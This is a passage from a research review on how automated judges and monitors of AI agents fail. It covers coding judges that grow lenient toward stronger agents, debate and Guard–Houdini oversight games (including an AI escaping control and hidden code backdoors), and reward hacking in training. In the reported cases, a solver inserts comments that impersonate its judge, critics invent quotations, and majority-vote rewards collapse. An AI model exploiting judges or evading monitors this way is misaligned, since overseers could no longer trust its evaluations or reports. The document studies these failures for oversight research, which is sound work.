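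People chose or wrote most of the tasks, and AgentJudgeBench used a fixed pipeline with quality checks. None of the tasks came from a proposer that was rewarded for novelty. The selection was often strict. OSReward's annotators drafted about 1,500 instructions and kept about 800 after removing those that were ambiguous, impossible to answer or unsuited to the software. These faults became common in R-Zero's questions, so the ordinary benchmark scores may overstate how well a detector would judge unfiltered tasks. Scores on the hard sets could understate it, because the designers deliberately collected confusing cases that a proposer might rarely produce.

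## Comparisons of one judge across weaker and stronger solvers

In an open-ended system, the solver improves over time while the judge often stays the same. Researchers can test how this affects the verdicts by giving one judge attempts by weaker and stronger solvers at the same tasks. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* makes the most direct comparison of this kind. It examines whether a difference in judged success reflects a difference in actual success, because software companies often use a fixed judge to decide whether a new version of an agent is better than the old one.

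### Thirty-five coding agents and the same judges

The main data come from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues from GitHub. An agent writes a patch (a set of changes to the code), which counts as resolving the issue if it passes the project's own tests. The study used public submissions from 35 agents on 250 issues. The agents all ran on mini-SWE-agent, a simple program that lets a language model use a command line, but they used different models and settings. The weakest agent resolved 20.0 percent of the issues and the strongest 77.6 percent.

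Three judges read each issue and patch and decided whether the patch resolved the issue. They saw neither the test results nor the agent's name. A fourth judge, Claude Opus 5.5, returned only partial data because of an outage.

Agents fail on different issues, so the study did not compare their overall false acceptance rates directly. It compared each agent's failed patches with other agents' failed patches on the same issue, then checked whether agents with relatively high false acceptance also resolved more issues. The last two columns below give the Spearman correlation between the two, which is 1 if the rankings match exactly and 0 if they are unrelated.

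| Judge | Median false acceptance | Range across the 35 agents | Median false rejection | Correlation with ability, 35 agents | Correlation with ability, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 7.5–95.0% | 9.6% | 0.827 | 0.905 |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 9.5–90.0% | 13.1% | 0.764 | 0.976 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 2.0–69.0% | 22.2% | 0.865 | 0.952 |

On the same issues, the judges accepted failed patches from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the weaker half. They also accepted the stronger agents' successful patches more often, but by a smaller margin. The difference between true and false acceptance (T − F) therefore shrank as ability rose, with an average correlation of −0.747. Chance does not explain this pattern, because shuffling the verdicts among agents with the same result on the same issue reduced the correlations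 to about zero, and none of 200 shuffles produced correlations close to the real ones.

The follow-up used eight configurations of OpenHands, a different coding agent, on the same 250 issues. The average correlation between ability and false acceptance was 0.944, and only 4 of the 40,320 possible orderings of eight agents give a correlation that strong. The follow-up was planned after the first results but before any of the new verdicts. Because it reused the same issues, it extends the finding to other agents but not to other tasks.

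Even when a judge has a higher false acceptance rate on a stronger solver, a smaller share of the successes in the archive can be false, because the stronger solver fails less often. Suppose a weak solver succeeds on 20 percent of its attempts, and the judge accepts 80 percent of its successes and 10 percent of its failures. One in three of its recorded successes is false. If a stronger solver succeeds on 75 percent of its attempts at the same tasks, and the judge accepts 95 percent of its successes and 60 percent of its failures, only 17 percent of its recorded successes are false. But an open-ended system changes its tasks. If the proposer makes them harder until the stronger solver succeeds half the time, and the judge's error rates stay the same, 39 percent of the recorded successes are false.

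### Why a strong agent's failures are harder to catch

The most likely explanation is that a strong agent's failures look more like successes. For example, a weak agent might edit the wrong file, while a strong agent might fix the reported bug but miss one case that the tests cover. The data include 271 empty patches, which are obvious failures, and every judge rejected all of them. Excluding them lowers the average correlation only from 0.819 to 0.777, so most of the pattern must come from less obvious differences. This explanation fits the results but is untested, because the study did not measure how closely each failed patch resembled a correct one.

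The study tested whether judges are misled by what agents write about their own work. For 2,100 combinations of agent and issue, each judge saw the patch alone, the patch with the agent's final message, and the patch with the same agent's message from a different issue. Adding the agent's own message changed false acceptance by −1.5, −0.5 and +0.6 percentage points for the three judges, none distinguishable from zero. This fits the earlier finding that a judge of customer-service agents did only slightly better without the closing message. The judges in the main experiment saw no messages, so the patches themselves must have misled them.

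Another possibility is that some of the "failed" patches were correct. Tests can require details missing from the issue, such as the exact wording of an error message, and this could cause more of a strong agent's correct patches to fail. To check, the study used another model, GPT-5.5, to assess 489 patches alongside the official fix and the tests. GPT-5.5 disagreed with the test result for 23 percent of the failed patches that most judges had accepted, so many of those acceptances may have been correct. But it disagreed about equally often for strong and weak agents, and adjusting the false acceptance rates for its assessments barely changed their correlation with ability. GPT-5.5 may make the same mistakes as the judges. The study has prepared the same patches for two human reviewers, but neither has labelled any yet.

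### Ability and style change together

The study's results on tau-bench, a simulated customer-service benchmark, show how a solver's habits can affect a judge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o each attempted 155 airline and retail tasks four times. A program checked the final state of the database to decide whether each attempt had succeeded. Claude was the stronger agent, succeeding on 71.1 percent of retail attempts compared with 62.0 percent for GPT-4o.

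Three of the four judges accepted Claude's failed conversations 17 to 23 percentage points more often than GPT-4o's on the same tasks. This matches the coding results, but the comparison covers only two agents, so any difference between them could explain the gap. The fourth judge, GPT-6 Sol, instead rejected so many of Claude's successful conversations that it rated GPT-4o 17.8 points better than Claude in retail, when GPT-4o was 9.0 points worse.

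The benchmark's policy forbids an agent from calling a tool and replying to the customer in the same turn. Claude did this an average of 7.4 times per successful retail conversation, and GPT-4o 0.5 times. GPT-6 Sol cited the rule in 31.7 percent of its explanations for rejecting Claude's successful conversations, but never when it rejected GPT-4o's. The judges' instructions said that a successful agent must follow the policy, so GPT-6 Sol applied a stricter standard than the database check did. Its errors depended on whether the agent had this habit, which has little to do with the agent's ability.

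The coding agents could differ in similar ways. Their models come from different developers and were released at different times, and some had settings that allowed more reasoning. The OpenHands configurations also had different computing budgets. Comparing failures on the same issue largely removes the effect of agents failing on different tasks, but it cannot separate a model's ability from the way it writes code. If stronger models also write tidier patches, the judges may be reacting to the tidiness. An experiment could test this by rewriting strong and weak agents' failed patches in one style and checking whether the difference in false acceptance remains.

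### Calibrating the judge on an older solver

A designer might label some of an early solver's attempts, measure the judge's error rates, and use them to correct later verdicts. The earlier formula for this correction is (observed rate − F) / (T − F). If the error rates have changed since the designer measured them, the correction introduces an error of its own. Let the subscript "old" mark the rates measured on the old solver and "new" mark the true values for the new one. The error in the new solver's estimated success rate is then

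error = [p_new(T_new − T_old) + (1 − p_new)(F_new − F_old)] / (T_old − F_old).

The numerator is the change in the judge's behaviour, weighted by how often the new solver succeeds and fails. The denominator is less than 1 for any imperfect judge, so dividing by it magnifies the change, most of all when the judge is weak.

In an invented example, the old solver succeeds 60 percent of the time, with T = 0.90 and F = 0.50, and the new solver succeeds 64 percent of the time, with T = 0.92 and F = 0.60.

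| | Old solver | New solver | Apparent improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 60.0% | 64.0% | 4.0 points |
| Judged success rate | 74.0% | 80.5% | 6.5 points |
| Corrected with the old solver's error rates | 60.0% | 76.2% | 16.2 points |

Two errors partly cancel in the uncorrected judge's estimate of the improvement, leaving it off by 2.5 points. The judge distinguishes poorly between successes and failures, which makes the improvement look smaller, and its leniency toward the new solver makes the improvement look larger. The correction removes the first error but magnifies the second.

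The study used each of the three judges to compare 20 pairs of older and newer coding agents. Correcting for the judge's error rates on the old agent raised the average error in the measured improvement from 3.8 to 19.5 points and made 59 of the 60 comparisons worse. The correction also magnifies sampling noise, so it would increase the error even for a judge that treats all agents alike. In simulations of such a judge, however, the error grew only 1.7-fold on average, compared with about fivefold in the real data. The correction also increased the error about fourfold on tau-bench and from 4.3 to 6.7 points on AgentRewardBench.

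The uncorrected judges were still useful for rough comparisons. They ranked the 35 coding agents similarly to the tests, though they tended to be overconfident on close pairs. In eight of the 60 comparisons, a judge found a statistically clear improvement where the tests did not, but no judge clearly preferred an agent that the tests showed to be clearly worse.

The study recommends obtaining trustworthy results for a random sample of tasks that both the old and the new agent have attempted. Rechecking the judge on old labelled attempts would not reveal the problem, because the judge hasn't changed. The judge's verdicts on the other tasks can make the estimate from this sample slightly more precise. With 80 labelled coding tasks, they narrowed the margin of error by about 5 percent.

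### Harder tasks do not always draw more false acceptances

The study examined task difficulty as well as solver ability, measuring difficulty by how many of the other agents solved the task. If judges get worse as tasks get harder, they should accept failed attempts as successes most often on tasks that no other agent solved.

On AgentRewardBench the opposite happened, and the hardest tasks had the lowest false acceptance rate. The data cover 1,106 expert-labelled runs by four web agents on 300 tasks, with verdicts from 15 automatic evaluators. Averaged over the 14 evaluators based on language models, false acceptance was 12.4 percent on tasks that no other agent solved, and 23 to 26 percent on tasks that at least one other agent solved. Part of the difference arises because the tasks come from several benchmarks and the agents fail on different ones. After the study adjusted for this, the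 relation was about half as strong. It had the same direction for all 15 evaluators but was statistically clear for only four.

In coding, the judges falsely accepted failed patches most often on the issues that few agents solved, contrary to the study's prediction that the same relation would hold. The fitted rate of false acceptance was 48, 38 and 39 percentage points higher for the three judges on an issue that no other agent solved than on one that every other agent solved. After adjustment for the agent and the software project, the difference was still 20 to 24 points. On tau-bench, the study found no clear relation in either direction.

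The reasons for the difference are unknown. On an easy web task, a failed attempt may come close to success and look convincing, but on a hard one the agent may get obviously stuck. With code, a judge may recognise a wrong patch for an easy issue because it can work out the right fix itself, as the internal-solver model would predict. The study tests neither explanation, and the number of other agents that solved a task doesn't show how close a particular attempt came to success.

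The solver's ability had a more consistent effect. On AgentRewardBench, all 15 evaluators accepted failures by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest agent, more often than other agents' failures on the same tasks (by 5.0 points on average). They all accepted failures by Llama 3.3, the weakest agent, less often (by 6.7 points on average). Four agents are too few to establish a statistically reliable trend, but the direction matches the coding results.

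The claim that detectors get worse as an open-ended system advances therefore combines the effects of a stronger solver and harder tasks. For coding, both raise false acceptance, so they would reinforce each other. For web tasks, greater difficulty may partly offset the effect of a stronger solver.

The difference also affects the earlier example of a learnability filter, whose lower cut-off is a judged success rate of 0.3. At a false acceptance rate of 12.4 percent, the filter would drop a web task that the solver always fails. At the coding judges' median rates of 40 to 66 percent, it would keep a coding issue that the solver always fails to fix. The coding judges saw only the issue and the patch. A system that also ran tests would do better, but a newly invented task has no independent test suite unless something creates one.

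### Errors that judges and solvers share

A judge that makes the same mistakes as the solver will not notice them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) argues that this similarity weakens oversight of one model by another. One of the several judges in its experiments, Gemma-2-27b-it, assessed dozens of models ranging from 135 million to 72 billion parameters. Some belonged to the judge's own Gemma family and so probably resemble it more than the others do.

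*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* found only mixed evidence that judges favour their own family. On AgentRewardBench, a judge based on Claude 3.7 accepted Claude's failures 5.7 percentage points more often than other agents' failures on the same tasks, while the Llama judge accepted Llama's failures 7.9 points less often. Only three of 14 such comparisons were statistically clear, and they were not all in the same direction. Favouring their own family also cannot fully explain the coding results, because judges from both Google and OpenAI became more lenient as ability rose across agents built on models from many companies.

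The evidence that judges share errors with one another is better. On the coding issues, a majority vote of the three judges misestimated the improvement between versions by 4.3 points on average, versus 3.8 for a single judge. Averaging the judges' stated probabilities reduced the error only to 3.0 points. On tau-bench, where the judges' errors went in opposite directions, requiring three of four judges to accept reduced the error to 2.7 points for airline tasks and 0.5 for retail. Adding judges therefore helps when they make different mistakes, but a designer needs some trustworthy labels to tell whether they do.

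### Weak judges of strong debaters

A second line of research tests whether a weak judge, given help, can supervise a stronger model. One form of help is debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers and the judge reads the exchange and chooses between the answers. Researchers hope that a false claim is easier to recognise after an equally capable opponent has attacked it.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested this on nine sets of two-option questions, using 128 questions from each. Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters, and the judges were either the same model or one of three weaker ones. On three of the question sets, the debaters could also read an article that the judge could not see. The other sets covered mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, and one included images.

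The table compares judging after a debate with simply answering the question alone.

| Judge | Debaters have an article the judge can't see | Text questions without an article |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Debate no better | Debate worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Debate better | Debate slightly better |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Debate better | No clear difference |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 (same model as the debaters) | Debate better | Debate worse |

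Debate clearly helped only when the debaters had information that the judge lacked, and even then every judge did better when it read the article itself. When the debaters and the judge differed only in ability, which is closer to the case of a solver becoming more capable than its judge, debate helped little or not at all. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judges' training had prepared them to answer questions directly but not to assess debates.

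Another of their experiments more closely resembles ordinary success detection. A single model, called a consultant, chose the answer it thought right and argued for it while the judge asked questions. The judge was about as convinced when the consultant had chosen wrongly as when it had chosen correctly. T and F were therefore nearly equal, and the verdict gave little evidence of whether the answer was right. When a second model argued against the chosen answer, the judge caught many more of the wrong choices but also rejected more of the right ones.

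Kenton and colleagues also varied the debaters while keeping the judge fixed. With more persuasive debaters, the judge became somewhat more accurate on questions about an article it could not see, and its accuracy hardly changed on other questions. This differs from the coding results, probably because both sides of a debate get stronger together. Models also found it easier to argue for the correct answer than for the wrong one on most kinds of question, and a reference-free judge of a single solver has neither advantage.

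### A formula for the gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to describe mathematically how the chance of successful oversight depends on the abilities of both models. They set up four games in which one model, the Guard, tries to stop or catch another, the Houdini. They recorded how often each model beat each other model, and converted the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Each model received one rating as a Guard (G) and another as a Houdini (H), and the Guard's chance of winning is

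1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

With equal ratings, the chance is 50 percent. If the Houdini is 400 points ahead, it is about 9 percent.

These ratings measure skill at one game. Engels and colleagues measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models. They propose that skill at a game stays flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rises linearly with general ability, and levels off once further gains in ability no longer help. The last column below estimates the chance of successful oversight when the Houdini is 400 points ahead in general ability.

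| Game | What the Guard must do | As general ability rises | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one hidden killer among the players | Both improve, the Guard faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Choose the correct side | The judge improves, the debaters stay level | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot hidden harmful behaviour in a program | The Houdini improves much faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep a simulated AI from escaping | The Guard improves, the Houdini stays level | 9.4% |

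The estimates assume that the straight lines continue beyond the tested models. They also allow oversight in stages, with each trusted model checking a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. The result for debate is less impressive than it looks, because a judge that picks a side at random is right half the time.

The fitted lines show why the result can depend on how capable the two models are, as well as on the gap between them. If skill at a game rises equally fast with general ability in both roles, only the gap matters. If it rises faster in one role, the chance of success also depends on the models' overall capability. With the same gap, oversight could then succeed more or less often with two very capable models than with two weak ones, depending on the game.

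The backdoor game's result also differs from the coding study's. Stronger models won more often mainly because more of their backdoors worked. Their working backdoors were no more likely to fool the Guard than those of weaker models. However, the models were deliberately hiding something, and Engels and colleagues note that people would often find the backdoors obvious. An agent that honestly tries to fix a bug and fails may leave different evidence.

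### A fixed judge and a solver in training

The comparisons so far used solvers of fixed ability. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) followed one solver as it improved. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model acting as judge supplies the reward. The solver was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and the tasks were competition-style mathematics problems. The judge could solve about 67 percent of the test problems itself. The solver started slightly below that and soon overtook it.

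The judge voted eight times on each solution without seeing the correct answer, and the solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour. As training continued, the reward rose while the judge's verdicts became less accurate, and the solver's real accuracy peaked and then fell. The solver had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and about 90 percent of its solutions contained them by 30 percent of the way through training. The judge's written assessments also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

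In the debate version, the same model also learned to act as a critic, arguing that the solution was wrong and earning the votes that the solver lost. The judge's accuracy stayed stable for much longer with the critic than without it. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed close to that level, whereas without the critic it peaked at 72.6 percent and then declined. A solver trained with an answer checker instead of the judge reached 77.3 percent, so the critic closed about 45 percent of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the checker.

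This result is more favourable to debate than the 2024 one, where the models had not been trained to debate. Training seems to matter, since critics that were not trained alongside the solver brought no improvement. Kenton and colleagues also cite *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) for the finding that debate without training helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

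The critic can also exploit the judge. Without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will usually learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains it.

They also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words. The solver then exploited it sooner, and a critic alone gave less protection. Letting the solver reply to the critic brought its accuracy nearly back to the level reached with the normal judge and a critic. But the critic behaved worse, inventing quotations from the solution and falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem, and the weakened judge often believed it.

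The decline in the judge's accuracy cannot be attributed to the solver's ability alone, because the solver was also learning what this judge rewards. The test with the weakened judge has a similar problem, because it widened the gap by making the judge worse. Wang (2026) tries to separate those two causes in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*

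## Experiments that train a solver against an imperfect judge

Training a solver against a judge, unlike measuring the judge's error rates, changes the solver. Reinforcement learning makes whatever the judge accepts more common, including wrong answers, so the false acceptance rate can rise even though the judge stays the same.

Suppose 90 percent of a solver's wrong answers are muddled and 10 percent are fluent, and the judge accepts 5 percent of the muddled ones and 80 percent of the fluent ones. Its false acceptance rate is 12.5 percent. Fluent wrong answers earn far more reward than muddled ones, so training makes them more common. Once they make up 90 percent of the wrong answers, the rate is 72.5 percent. A judge with purely random errors would not cause this shift, because it would not favour any kind of wrong answer.

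In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model (a network that scores answers) in place of human opinion, trained smaller ones to imitate it, and then optimised a language model's answers to score well on the smaller ones. The large model's scores for these answers rose at first and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) cites later work that found the same rise and fall in training without a separate reward model.

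### Twelve combinations of solver and judge

Wang trained two small Qwen2.5 solvers, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Both had already been trained on 2,000 worked solutions. At each training step, the solver generated eight answers to each of eight problems. A frozen judge received each problem and answer, but not the correct result. The judge was prompted to say whether the final answer was correct, and the reward rose with its preference for "Yes" over "No". The algorithm then raised the probability of answers that scored above the average for their problem.

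The experiments used eight judges from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families in 12 combinations, each with two to four runs of at least 150 steps. The table orders the combinations by the judge's AUC before training. To measure false acceptance, Wang fixed a cut-off at which the judge initially accepted 80 percent of correct answers. "Depth" is the share of the possible increase in false acceptance that occurred, so a rise from 20 to 60 percent would be a depth of 0.5. The depth figures and the later false acceptance figures cover steps 101 to 150, and accuracy was measured on 200 problems kept out of training.

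| Judge | Solver | AUC | False acceptance, start | False acceptance, later | Depth | Accuracy, start to step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5B | 0.885 | 16.1% | 47% | 0.37 | 33% to 33% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5B | 0.873 | 21.8% | 54% | 0.41 | 61% to 61% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.5B | 0.844 | 26.5% | 86% | 0.82 | 33% to 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5B | 0.842 | 28.2% | 76% | 0.67 | 33% to 30% |
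| OLMo-2-7B | 0.5B | 0.829 | 26.8% | 89% | 0.85 | 33% to 21% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.5B | 0.808 | 35.9% | 78% | 0.65 | 61% to 59% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.5B | 0.762 | 45.0% | 91% | 0.83 | 33% to 11% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.5B | 0.759 | 43.0% | 99% | 0.99 | 33% to 2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.5B | 0.740 | 44.9% | 99% | 0.98 | 33% to 9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.5B | 0.702 | 54.7% | 99% | 0.98 | 61% to 46.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.5B | 0.697 | 53.9% | 91% | 0.80 | 61% to 44% |
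| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5B | 0.677 | 55.5% | 98% | 0.97 | 61% to 43% |

False acceptance rose in every combination. Averaged over runs, accuracy never rose more than 4 points above its starting level, about as much as chance could produce. Under the Qwen2.5-3B judge, acceptance of the 0.5B solver's answers to the held-out problems rose from 57 to 91 percent, while their accuracy fell from 33 to 25 percent. By these figures, at least 42 percent of the accepted answers were wrong before training and at least 72 percent afterwards.

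Most of the wrong answers that the judges accepted contained ordinary mistakes. In one problem, Randy draws 5 pictures, Peter draws 3 more than Randy, and Quincy draws 20 more than Peter. The 1.5B solver worked out 5, 8 and 28 but gave their sum as 31 instead of 41. Qwen2.5-7B, the best judge in the experiment, accepted the answer. Wang and an AI agent read 220 answers that the judges had accepted but automatic marking had scored as wrong. The first error was a wrong plan in 127 of them, an arithmetic mistake in 54, and a misread quantity in 28.

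The accepted wrong answers were shorter than the rejected ones in 11 of the 12 combinations, so a preference for longer answers does not explain the result. Wang also found nothing like the comments impersonating the judge in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues. Wang's solvers were far less capable than theirs and may have been too weak to discover such a trick.

In 11 combinations, the solvers' accuracy rose at first during training. A solver samples its words partly at random in training, but on the held-out test it always uses the most probable word. After 50 steps with the 3B judge, the 1.5B solver's accuracy had risen by 23 points with random sampling but by only 3.5 points, within the range of chance, with the most probable words. It had mostly become more consistent at giving answers it was already most likely to give. Rewarding correct answers had the same early effect, so a rising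 success rate can exaggerate what a solver has learned even if the detector is perfect.

### Rewarding correct answers instead

Wang repeated the training with a reward for correct answers instead of the judges' rewards. The 1.5B solver improved by 5.4 points on 500 held-out problems (95 percent interval, 1.3 to 9.6), so the judges' rewards explain why this solver had not improved before.

The 0.5B solver improved by only 2.2 points, and the interval of −1.5 to 5.9 includes zero, so the judges may not be the reason it failed to improve under them. But they probably did cause its losses, because it kept nearly all of its accuracy when trained on correct answers and fell to 2 percent under OLMo-2-1B. The control had two runs per solver and lasted only 150 steps. Longer training might have helped the smaller solver.

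### Is it the gap or the judge?

Solvers exploited some judges much sooner and to a greater extent than others, and there are two explanations. The gap explanation is that exploitation depends on the difference in ability between judge and solver. Kenton and colleagues say that reward hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the solver, and the oversight formula from Engels and colleagues is also based on a difference in ability. The judge explanation is that exploitation depends on how well the judge separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever the solver's ability.

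To separate the two explanations, Wang compared combinations in which a poorer judge had a larger lead over its solver. He measured the lead as

capability gap = logit(judge's AUC) − logit(solver's starting accuracy),

where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)). For the 3B judge and the 0.5B solver, this is 1.69 + 0.71 = 2.40. A larger lead should protect the judge if the gap explanation is right. Wang chose two pairs of combinations for this test before running the 3B judge.

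| Pair | Solver and judge | Judge's lead | Steps until depth reached 0.5 | Final depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5B solver, 3B judge | 2.40 | 26 | 0.82 |
| A | 1.5B solver, 7B judge | 1.49 | 90 | 0.41 |
| B | 0.5B solver, 1.5B judge | 1.76 | 19 | 0.98 |
| B | 1.5B solver, 3B judge | 0.99 | 37 | 0.65 |

Both pairs contradict the gap explanation, because the judge with the larger lead failed sooner and to a greater degree. In pair A, the solver reached a depth of 0.5 about 3.5 times as fast against the judge with the larger lead.

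Across all 12 combinations, depth had a rank correlation of −0.69 with the judge's AUC (95 percent interval −0.94 to −0.14), so depth tended to be smaller with better judges. Its correlation with the capability gap was −0.30 (−0.80 to 0.34). AUC looks like the better explanation, but the interval for the difference between the two correlations extends to zero, so 12 combinations cannot formally separate them. The two measures are hard to tell apart with only two solvers because, for each solver, the gap is the logit of the AUC minus a constant.

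Almost all the judges were also at least as large as the solver. The exception, Qwen3-0.6B, solved 58.5 percent of the held-out problems, while the 1.5B solver it judged solved 61 percent. It failed no sooner than Qwen2.5-1.5B did with the same solver. But it came from a different model family, and both judges ended up accepting nearly every wrong answer, so there was little room for one to fail worse than the other. The experiment therefore counts against the gap explanation when the judge is stronger than the solver. It hardly tests what happens when the judge is much weaker, as it would be if an open-ended system kept improving its solver and never replaced its judge.

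An older result offers some support for the judge explanation. Gao and colleagues compared solvers with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that both reached their best true score after moving about the same distance from their starting behaviour. True reward also fell short of expected reward by almost the same amount in both. Like Wang, they tested only two sizes of solver.

AUC does not fully explain depth either. With the 0.5B solver, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B had nearly identical AUCs but depths of 0.82 and 0.67. Within each family the larger judge gave way less, while judges of similar size from different families varied widely. Wang looked for a better early warning among eight other measures and tested the most promising one on three new judges. It ranked their depths less well than AUC did, though three judges are too few to be conclusive.

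Wang fixed the plan for each stage before its runs began, but he chose final depth as a measure only after seeing some results. Claude Opus 5.5, an AI system, ran the computations and wrote the manuscript under his direction. No independent group appears to have repeated the experiment.

### A model that judges its own answers

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) used Qwen3-4B as both solver and judge. The model answered GSM8K problems in a format that suppressed its reasoning and kept its accuracy near 20 percent. It then judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones. Training taught it to prefer the answers it had accepted to those it had rejected. The share of its answers that it accepted rose from 72 to 94 percent, but its accuracy stayed about the same.

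Since the judge changed along with the solver, it might have become more lenient. To check, Zhou had the original, untrained model judge wrong answers the solver gave before and after training. The untrained model accepted 65 percent of the earlier ones and 89 percent of the later ones, so the answers themselves had become more convincing. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by about 3 points and the difference between judged and true success hardly changed.

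The new wrong answers also misled judges that were not used in training. Llama-3.1-8B's false acceptance rate rose from 48 to 57 percent, Gemma-3-12B's from 76 to 92 percent, and Qwen3-14B's from 57 to 77 percent. A panel of judges from three model families, which accepted an answer only if every judge accepted it, accepted 55 percent of the wrong answers, up from 44 percent. Wang found weaker transfer when a Llama model re-scored wrong answers that had misled Qwen judges. Answers from training against the 3B and 7B judges partly misled the Llama model too, but answers from training against the 1.5B judge hardly did.

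In the notation used earlier, the amount by which judged success exceeds true success is

observed rate − p = (1 − p)F − p(1 − T),

which cannot be more than 1 − p, the share of answers that are wrong. In the main experiment, the limit was 79 percentage points and the difference reached 73.5. When the solver could reason freely, its accuracy was about 84 percent, the limit was 16 points, and the difference was 8.6, though this figure comes from a single run. Zhou concludes that what matters is how often the solver is wrong, not the difficulty of the benchmark as such. A proposer that makes tasks harder as the solver improves would therefore preserve the room for exploitation that improvement would otherwise remove.

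Zhou's results also qualify the earlier model of a judge that solves the task itself, in which the false acceptance rate cannot exceed the judge's own error rate. On the problems the solver got wrong, Zhou's judge was wrong about 7 percent of the time when it worked without seeing the solver's answers. When it saw those answers and was told to recompute them, it accepted 72 percent of them. Seeing an answer apparently influenced the judge's own calculations, so a judge that can solve a problem may still be easy to exploit.

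### Rewards for agreeing with oneself

Majority voting is even more vulnerable to this problem because training changes the detector as well as the solver. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model answer each question 32 times and rewarded the answers that matched the majority. They trained it separately on three sets of problems and tested it on other competition questions.

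At first, this worked almost as well as rewarding correct answers. On each training set, the model's best test accuracy was about double its starting level. On DAPO, the hardest set, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while a model rewarded for correct answers kept improving. The reward jumped as accuracy fell. After 1,200 steps, the model answered "1" to every question, along with incoherent text.

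Such behaviour earns the maximum reward because all 32 answers agree. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewarding the most common answer to a question drives its probability toward 1, whether or not it is right. In an example from *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a model trained on science problems calculated the correct mass of sugar for a solution, 68.4 grams, but gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel, and received full reward both times. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports sharp declines under majority voting for three other Qwen models.

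Wrong labels alone did not cause the collapse. When Shafayat and colleagues took the majority answers once from the untrained model and kept them fixed, training stayed stable and reached a similar accuracy. Many of the fixed labels must also have been wrong, but the solver could no longer change them by changing its own answers.

The difficulty of the questions also seems to affect collapse. The model collapsed later on MATH, an easier set, than on DAPO, and it did not collapse in three passes through the easiest third of DAPO. A second model, with 14 billion parameters, also collapsed on the full set but not on the easy third. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that on hard questions it is easier to learn to agree than to learn the mathematics. On the easy third, the agreement reward quickly reached about 0.9, so the model may have had little to gain from agreeing more. The researchers do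 not rule out a collapse with longer training.

They also found no collapse when they trained on a test set of only 30 questions. They suspect that the model soon settled on an answer to each question and stopped learning, whereas a large training set keeps supplying new questions on which the model can earn more reward by agreeing. If so, an open-ended system would be especially vulnerable to collapse, because it never runs out of new questions. A small sample with correct answers could show when to stop training (1 percent of DAPO was enough to find a point close to the peak), but a newly invented task has no such answers.

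### Gains that level off

A model can train on its own verdicts without collapsing. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) used puzzles in which the solver must work out which islanders always lie and which always tell the truth. The same model wrote solutions and judged them several times, and training used only solutions on which its verdicts mostly agreed. In the main experiments, the training puzzles had two or three islanders and the test puzzles had up to eight.

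| Training of Gemma 3 4B | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 31.0% |
| Own verdicts, one round | 40.7% |
| Own verdicts, with revised solutions | 42.2% |
| Own verdicts, three rounds | 44.1% |
| Own verdicts, easy puzzles before hard ones | 44.8% |
| Correct labels | 53.3% |

More elaborate methods helped only slightly. After one round of training on its own verdicts, the model reached at most 43.3 percent accuracy when the second round also used its own verdicts, and 53.2 percent when the second round used correct labels. The model could therefore still learn a good deal that it could not learn from its own verdicts.

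The gains also depended on the model's initial ability. A 1-billion-parameter version improved only from 7.8 to 8.4 percent, while a 12-billion-parameter version that revised its solutions after feedback reached 52.8 percent, close to the 53.6 percent it reached with correct labels. Qi and colleagues suggest that a model needs about 30 percent accuracy on these puzzles before its verdicts help more than they mislead.

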